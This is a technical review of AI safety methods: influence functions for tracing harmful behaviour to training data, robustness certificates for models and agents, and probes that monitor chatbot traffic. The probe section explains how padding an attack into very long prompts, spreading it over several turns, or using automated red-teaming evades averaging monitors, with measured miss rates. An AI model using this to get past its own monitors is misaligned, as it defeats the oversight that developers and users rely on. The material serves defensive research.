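Large networks usually don't finish training at even a local minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. One reason is that different parameters can produce the same model. Suppose a model's output is a × b and its loss is (ab − 1)². Then a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 both give zero loss, and the lowest points form a curve. The curvature along this curve is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. The other reason is that engineers often stop training early, to save computing power or avoid overfitting. The gradient is then not zero, and the curvature may be negative in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula is undefined under these conditions.

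In practice, researchers make two repairs. One is *damping*, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. In the two-parameter example, λ = 0.1 cuts the score for the flat direction from 1,000 to 9.9, but would cut the score for a direction with curvature 1 only from 1 to 0.91. With λ = 0.001, the flat direction would score 500. The choice of λ can therefore affect the scores more than the data does.

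The second repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The standard loss for language models, −ln(p), is convex in the outputs even though it is not convex in the parameters, so the Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative curvature. It can still be very different from the Hessian. If training of the a × b model stops at a = 0.5, b = 0.5, the curvatures are:

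| Direction | Hessian | Gauss–Newton | Gauss–Newton with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b rise together | −0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| a rises while b falls | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

The matrix in the last column always has an inverse, but it no longer describes the loss that training was minimising.

### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula does describe. It approximates the solution to a new problem, in which one starts from the finished parameters θˢ and minimises

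average of D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/N)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The Bregman divergence D measures how far the prediction on each training example has moved. The middle term makes the model worse on example z, and the other two keep its predictions and parameters close to what they were. Without the middle term, θˢ is the minimum by construction, even if training stopped early, so the gradient there is zero, as the derivation requires. The damped Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly the Hessian of this new objective at θˢ.

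The repaired formula estimates how the finished model would change if someone pushed it away from one example and held everything else nearly fixed. Bae and colleagues divide the gap between this estimate and real retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula addresses a different problem from retraining, one that starts from the finished model, keeps the parameters close to their old values, and does not continue the original training. The other two are errors from approximating a curve by a straight line and inverting the matrix imprecisely. In most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the effects of changing the problem.

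They also removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under three procedures:

| Network | Training again from scratch | Training on from the finished model | The new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
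| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but the columns differ greatly. For logistic regression with a standard penalty, where the loss is strongly convex, the estimates also matched the results of actual retraining.

This helped to explain earlier failures. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) had reported that estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep ones. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the cause unclear and tested the method where convexity holds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

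Bae and colleagues argue that the new question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They add that retraining an unfinished model has the drawback of partly measuring the effect of longer training. This defence is fair when the method is used to choose which documents to inspect. But a developer who says that a behaviour would not exist without certain documents is making a claim about retraining, which the table's first column does not support.

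### Tests on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models. It used the damped Gauss–Newton matrix and checked its estimates against the problem posed by Bae and colleagues, without retraining. Models of this size need further approximations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces that matrix with two smaller ones of a million entries each and ignores interactions between layers. EK-FAC refines this method.

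Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model.

These figures are not success rates. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the important ones may have been missing. The questions were also chosen so that each model got half of its set wrong, and the larger model's questions were more obscure.

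For mathematical questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 7.4% of questions with the smaller model and to none with the larger. Many of the influential documents explained the method. For the 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included an explanation or code for calculating slopes in 16 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. A developer who looks only for documents that resemble a bad output could therefore miss the ones from which the model learned the underlying skill.

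Retraining can also establish where a model learned something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) picked facts and grammatical patterns, then trained one small GPT-2 model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the relevant sentences. They kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have made the difference for these items, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

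They compared three ways of handling the curvature: GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. GradSim ignores the curvature and measures only how similar the gradients of the query and the training sentence are. TrackStar estimates it from correlations among compressed gradients. Each method's score was the share of the ten sentences it ranked most influential that contained the relevant fact or pattern.

The best method scored 86% on sentences such as "There are few cars". The best scores were at most 51% on questions such as "Which girls ran?" and on words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. The best score was 30% on reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and on facts it was 35% for one corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was always the weakest, so curvature information does help. But a standard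 word-matching search found relevant sentences for reflexives 100% of the time. It also equalled the best method on the "Which girls ran?" questions, though it did worse on everything else.

These scores came from comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect one and ranking training sentences by the difference in influence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives and words like "anymore", so a developer tracing a harmful answer might first have to write a suitable harmless counterpart. Unrelated features of the text also affected the rankings. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly because the method adjusts for gradient size and so gives more weight to a single name in a short text.

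Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether highly ranked sentences matter even when they don't contain the target pattern. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside all sentences that directly showed the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model. For every pattern and all five starting models, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. So Sindlinger and colleagues' scores probably understate how many of the top sentences are relevant.

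This looks much better than the results of Bae and colleagues, although these models do not satisfy the formula's conditions either. One likely reason is that errors large enough to hide the effect of a single example partly average out over 60,000 sentences. The success is also limited, because it shows that the ranking picks out important data in models with 67 million parameters, but not that the formula predicts how much a model will change.

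### Alternatives to the inverse Hessian

*Unrolled differentiation* does not require training to reach a minimum. It follows the training run step by step and calculates how a small change in one example's weight carries through to the final parameters. For one parameter with curvature h, learning rate η and example gradient g, the accumulated effect r changes at each step according to

r_new = (1 − ηh)·r_old + ηg

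With h = 0.001, η = 0.1 and g = 1, r reaches 95 after 1,000 steps and 632 after 10,000. It approaches the inverse-Hessian value of 1,000 only after much longer training. If h is 0, r is 100 after 1,000 steps, and the inverse-Hessian formula is undefined. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes the same point about flat directions and introduces SOURCE, a version that needs less compute. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the curvature and gradients stay statistically the same within each.

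*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) carried out the calculation exactly. The paper removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared the predicted losses with those of retrained models. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

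MAGIC predicts how different training data would have changed one particular model, with the same starting parameters and data order. It requires training to be smooth, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles its effect, and many standard training procedures have to be modified to achieve this. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so nobody is likely to run it on a frontier model's full training. Accuracy fell as the share of training data removed grew to 20%, because a straight-line prediction gets worse farther from the original dataset.

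Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of possible models. In one of their small experiments, removing a particular data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. This could matter for safety. Suppose that removing some data changes the rate of harmful answers from 1% in every run to 10% in one run out of ten and zero in the others. The average is still 1%, but a developer who trains only once might get the bad model. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation if training lasts long enough, as in the earlier example. The proof does not require convexity, so it offers one explanation of why influence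 functions can work for neural networks.

The Bayesian version avoids inverting a matrix. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample many parameter settings close to the finished ones and measure the covariance of the losses on the training example and the query, which shows whether they rise and fall together. Near a minimum, the sampled parameters spread out most along the flattest directions, so this covariance gives approximately the same result as the inverse Hessian. A penalty on distance from the finished parameters plays the same role as damping.

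This method predicted the results of retraining an image classifier about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse for a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On larger language models it was up to 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but they did not compare its predictions with retraining results for those models.

### Finding harmful data and removing it

The most direct safety evidence comes from fine-tuning, where retraining is practical. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored the harmful examples by influence, filtered them by score and retrained. The misalignment became substantially stronger or weaker depending on which examples they kept. The scores therefore identified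 examples that affected the misalignment, but filtering by a simple rating of how harmful each example looked also worked. Scores from one model were less useful for filtering another model's data.

*Concept Influence* (2026) likewise reports that removing small, highly influential sets of examples predictably changes bad behaviour. It suggests that filtering groups of related examples may be more reliable than judging each example separately.

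Other tests only check whether a method can find harmful examples in a mixed dataset. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) did this with nearly 100% precision using a method based on the model's internal representations, and found that text length distorts gradient-based scores. Finding harmful examples is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it does not show that the model would behave well without them.

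The standard method predicts the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the influence of its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that effects add up this way because of the straight-line approximation, and not because real retraining works that way. If two documents both teach a model how to make a poison, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both may eliminate the knowledge. Each document's influence could then be close to zero, as would the sum, and a developer who relied on that sum could wrongly conclude that the documents were harmless.

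A developer may also want to remove the effect of data without retraining. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) describes using the formula to estimate what the parameters would have been without the unwanted data. This requires the formula to give the right size of change as well as a correct ranking. In the two-parameter example, the damped formula with λ = 0.1 moves the flat parameter only about 1% as far as the undamped formula does. An edit that is too small could leave most of the behaviour in place even though the developer has formally removed the data.

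A developer can check whether particular training data caused a fine-tuned model's behaviour by retraining twice, once without the suspect data and once without an equal number of random examples, and comparing how the two models behave. Repeating the original training of a large model in this way is usually too expensive. The developer can still test whether an edited model misbehaves, but passing that test would not show that the suspect documents caused the original behaviour.

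## Convex bounds and added noise in robustness certificates

Influence functions assume a property of convex losses that large networks lack. Robustness certificates also rely on a mathematically convenient property, but engineers build it in, so it cannot turn out to be false.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no input within a stated distance of a given input changes a model's output. Certificates are needed because of adversarial examples. An attacker can usually change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Testing a defence against known attacks is not enough, because stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A certificate covers every input within that distance, including those nobody has tried.

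The two most common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single coordinate, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5.

### A triangle around each unit

Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". To certify the answer, a verifier must show that the cat score stays above the dog score for every image within the chosen distance of the original, so it needs a lower bound on the cat score minus the dog score. Every known method of finding the exact minimum of this difference can take exponential time.

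The difficulty comes from non-linear units such as ReLU, which turns an input z into max(0, z). Suppose z can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. The graph of the output runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (3, 3). This bent line is not a convex set, since the straight line between its two ends leaves it. The verifier therefore replaces it with the smallest convex region that contains it, which is the triangle with those three points as corners. The top edge has a slope of 3/4, so the output x must satisfy

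x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ ¾(z + 1)

At z = 0, the ReLU's true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.75. In general, if z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the triangle's top edge is u(z − l)/(u − l). If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear over its input range and needs no triangle.

Replacing each ReLU with a triangle turns the search for the smallest difference between the scores into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The triangles allow everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so the calculated minimum is never above the true one. If the calculated minimum is positive, the certificate is valid. If it is negative, the network may still be robust, but the verifier has not proved it.

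### How the slack grows

A single triangle causes no error in the final bound, because a linear program reaches its minimum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the true graph. The trouble starts when units combine. Suppose the next layer computes

y = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

for z between −1 and 3. The true value of y peaks at 1, when z = 1. But at that point the first triangle allows an output of 1.5 while the second still allows 0, so the verifier's upper bound on y is 1.5. If a later unit computes ReLU(y − 1), it never switches on in reality. The verifier has to allow for outputs up to 0.5, and draws another triangle. Wider ranges also make larger triangles. If z ranges from −2 to 6, the excess at 0 is 1.5.

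Methods that use less computation give looser bounds. Interval bounds record only the lowest and highest value of each number, not how the numbers depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One unit adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so both results lie between −2 and 2. Adding the two results gives twice the first input, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. Repeating these steps five times would make the range 32 times too wide. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some hidden units to save memory, the output bounds moved by about 4 to 6 on a four-layer network and by more than 700 on a six-layer one. The bounds were still valid, but far too loose to prove much.

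### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how much verification could improve with better triangles. They showed that many verification methods, though derived in different ways, were versions of the same relaxation, and that none could outperform a version using the tightest region for every unit. They then ran this best version on small image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

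The improvement was small. In one digit classifier trained to resist attacks, an exact solver showed that an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.1 would cause errors on 16–34% of test images. The result is a range because the solver ran out of time on some images. The best triangles could guarantee only an error rate of at most 62%, and a much faster approximation gave 71%. Most of the slack therefore came from the triangles themselves. The method did better on a network trained to lower such bounds, where the exact error rate was 14.5% and the best triangles gave 17.2%. Certificates work much better when the developer has trained the network with certification in mind.

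The limit applies only to methods that treat each unit separately, as a function of its total input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoided it by bounding each unit as a function of all its individual inputs. Leading verifiers also split the problem into cases. For each unit they split, z is negative in one case and not in the other, so ReLU is a straight line in each and the triangle is no longer needed. Splitting every uncertain unit gives an exact answer, but 30 such units can produce about a billion cases.

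### Certificates from added noise

*Randomized smoothing* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and doesn't require analysing the original network.

Suppose the network answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues worked out how far the share of cats could fall. In the worst case, the boundary between "cat" and everything else is a flat surface perpendicular to the shift. Its distance from the original image is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian stays below with probability p. The shift brings the image closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖/σ, which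 leaves a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. A shift of 0.5 would leave at least about 91% of the noisy copies classified as cats. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

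The theorem holds for any network, and its one assumption about the noise is satisfied by design. The radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from p alone, because any larger shift would change the answer of some classifier with the same p.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. At this confidence level, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the sample shows only that p is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

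The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The table shows the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet:

| Certified radius | σ | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy guaranteed within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network without noise, to get the accuracy back, has no guarantee.

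### The largest networks verified

Smoothing works with networks of any size, because it only has to run them. Methods that analyse the network itself are much further from handling networks of any size. An annual competition that measures their progress had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

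The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems allowed changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Language models are transformers, and the benchmark for testing verifiers on transformers had two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. A benchmark for text used networks with about 4,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times as large as VGG16 and 90,000 times as large as the larger of the two transformers.

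Useful networks can be hard to certify even when verifiers score highly in the competition. One benchmark used some of the best certifiable classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. One network classified 84% of the images correctly without an attack, but the verifier could certify only 66% against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. A similar network classified 57% correctly, and the verifier certified 35% against changes of up to 8/255.

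The software can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample to support their answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

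### When distance is a poor measure of danger

Even a flawless certificate covers only inputs within the chosen distance. A certificate for changes of 2/255 per pixel does not cover a sticker on a road sign or a photograph from another angle, since these change some pixels far more. One benchmark in the 2026 competition includes camera movement, but only of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

A certificate also does not show that the original output was right. If a model helps with a dangerous request, a certificate around that request proves that the model will also help with similar ones.

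Distance is even harder to interpret for text. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits, and acknowledges that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

Another approach is to build the region from examples. One task in the text benchmark is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence in the benchmark, researchers generated variants, turned them into vectors of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. If the verifier succeeds, the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that turns sentences into vectors.

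The shape of the region also matters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in a very small language model. The certificates distinguished the heads when the regions were shaped around sets of paraphrases, but not when each region was a ball of radius 0.002 around an input.

Scaling this up is difficult. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) built a region from the synonyms of each word in a sentence, but could not follow it through all of GPT-2. They instead built a separate region at each layer, without proving that it contained everything the synonyms could produce there. Replacing one word with a synonym also changed GPT-2's next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences they tested this way, so no method could have correctly certified those predictions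 as robust.

SmoothLLM adapts smoothing to chatbots, to defend against jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a request. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the original certificate, which assumes that the attack fails if at least k characters of the added string change. In a 168-character prompt that includes a 95-character string, changing 10% of the characters alters about nine in the string on average, so if k is 5, the attack fails in almost every copy.

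*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens the assumption by allowing an attack with k changed characters to still succeed with a small probability. Both versions depend on how the model reacts to an attack, unlike the theorem for image classifiers. A jailbreak written as an ordinary story might still work with dozens of typos, and a guarantee calculated for fragile strings would then give false reassurance.

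All these certificates concern a single label, such as harmful or harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that when a model writes text, each token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. Requiring the text to stay identical is also too strict, because a harmless answer can begin with many different words. The paper instead certifies that an attacker who tampers with the training data cannot produce a particular harmful output. It builds on an earlier method that splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Each altered example can change at most one vote, so if one token gets 60 votes and the runner-up gets 30, the result survives changes to any 14 examples. Distance here is the number of altered training examples, which at least reflects the effort an attack takes.

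An agent may have no original input from which to measure a distance. It reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, and an attacker who controls one of these sources can replace everything in it. An agent with a harmful goal could also do damage when nobody has altered its input.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software around the agent that hold whatever the model does. For example, a developer might prove that the software never deletes a file without approval. The proof covers only rules about actions, their arguments and the state of the system, so it could not show that an email the agent sends is honest. It also applies to a mathematical description of the software that leaves out timing, hardware faults and programs running at the same time.

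### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious plan replaces distance with a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a probability, based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

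Supporters of provably safe AI cite small demonstrations. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting the algorithm a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewriting it as ordinary code, and proving that the code works for all numbers. The speaker wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as they do with medicines. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn world models suitable for formal proof, since existing methods can already learn some with a measurable error. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority but describes such world models as still hard to build.

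Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker says one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

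*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a partial answer by proposing that the world model overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. The triangle overestimates in the same way, and doing this in a world model would make its errors cautious. But the triangle provably contains every output of the ReLU because both are simple formulas. Nobody can prove in the same way that a world model contains everything that could happen in a hospital or a power grid. If the model omits a way that disaster could happen, a proof based on it gives false reassurance.

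The case for formal proof is stronger for software, where a complete set of rules exists. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its Safeguarded AI programme in this direction. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's director described abandoning the selection process for its machine-learning track and widening its verification tools from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it, and that AI could close the gap by making formal verification faster and broader. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation* (2026) cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme, as evidence that proofs can eliminate whole classes of security flaws. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports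 verified software, but argues that it cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself, and that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those building generally capable systems.

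## Monitoring probes used on traffic they were not trained on

Nobody has a robustness certificate for a probe that monitors a chatbot's traffic, so developers measure the probe's error rate on test examples. If they then state in a safety case that the monitor misses 9% of attacks, they are assuming that the rate measured before release still holds in use.

This would be true if the test examples and the real traffic came from the same source. Otherwise, the miss rate depends on the mixture of attacks:

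miss rate in use = sum over types of (share of attacks of that type) × (miss rate for that type)

One of Google DeepMind's probes missed 9% of short, direct attacks and 42% of attacks from automated red-teaming. If one attack in ten comes from automated red-teaming and the rest are short and direct, the probe misses 12% overall. If half do, it misses 26%. Attackers choose the mixture, and they have an incentive to use more of the attacks that the probe is more likely to miss.

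### From token scores to one score

A model computes an activation for every token, so a linear probe gives a score for every token. To judge a whole conversation, the monitor has to combine these scores, and the simplest way is to average them:

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and w is the list of the probe's weights.

Suppose harmful tokens score 4, ordinary tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off when a prompt's average score is above 0. A prompt with 100 harmful and 100 ordinary tokens averages 1.5 and sets off the alarm. If someone puts the same 100 harmful tokens into a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9994. A prompt with no harmful tokens averages −1, which is only 0.0006 lower. Ordinary prompts differ from each other by far more than that, so lowering the threshold wouldn't help.

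An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps, but ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones in a long prompt. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens almost completely determine the score of the 200-token prompt. In the 900,000-token prompt, they have only a tenth of the total weight, and the score is −0.5.

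### The Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how much this matters in practice. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products.

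The researchers deliberately trained on one kind of traffic and tested on others. Nearly all of the 3,175 training prompts were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. They set the alarm thresholds using short prompts only. The test sets included long prompts, conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks and automated red-teaming. They made the long prompts by combining a short request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested harmless questions about security, such as how a past breach happened, because these closely resemble attacks.

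The table shows the error rates in per cent for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as an ordinary language model:

| Test set | Average | Attention | 20 maxima | Windowed maximum | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
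| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| *False alarms* | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Security questions, short | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security questions, several turns | 8.2 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The averaging probe caught 86% of short attacks and fewer than 1% of long ones. Testing it only on short prompts would not have revealed this failure, nor would ordinary use, because the probe also raised few false alarms on long prompts.

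### Replacing the average with a maximum

One repair is to use the highest token score instead of the average. In the example above, the maximum is 4 however much code surrounds the attack. But using the maximum causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because each additional token could have a stray high score. Suppose one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the extreme tail of the token scores, and short prompts provide very little information about that tail.

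The design with 20 maxima adds up the highest score from each of 20 sets of weights. It caught every long attack but raised a false alarm on 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 8% for a version with fewer maxima.

Kramár and colleagues preferred a compromise, which takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 4 among nine scoring −1 gives −0.5, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 4 give 4. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was not trained on long inputs. The researchers chose it after comparing designs on the test sets, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

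They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After trying about 2,500 designs, it also arrived at taking maxima, and its final design missed 4.8% of long attacks. However, the search had used some long inputs to score candidates, so this was not an entirely unseen shift.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. The probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. It still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of attacks from automated red-teaming, so the extra data mainly fixed the problem with long prompts.

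The windowed maximum missed similar shares of these attacks, 26% and 42%. The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and gradually become malicious, so they may contain no short passage that looks harmful by itself. Attackers who adapt to the defence remain an unsolved problem, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce such attackers' success.

The researchers combined the error rates into a single weighted average, which hides the differences between them. In this average, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the windowed probe's error was 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%. An earlier version of the measure gave missed attacks a fifth of their final weight, which led to stricter thresholds for raising an alarm. With those thresholds, the same probe design raised false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary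 short prompts, but missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of attacks from automated red-teaming.

### Asking a language model about the doubtful cases

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. Suppose a million short prompts include 100 attacks. The windowed probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Refusing every flagged prompt would therefore be a bad policy, and having a language model read all the traffic would be expensive.

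A *cascade* combines a probe with a language model. It accepts prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and leaves the rest for the language model to classify. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could have a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone while using it on fewer than 10% of prompts. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers found the best thresholds by trying many of them on the test data.

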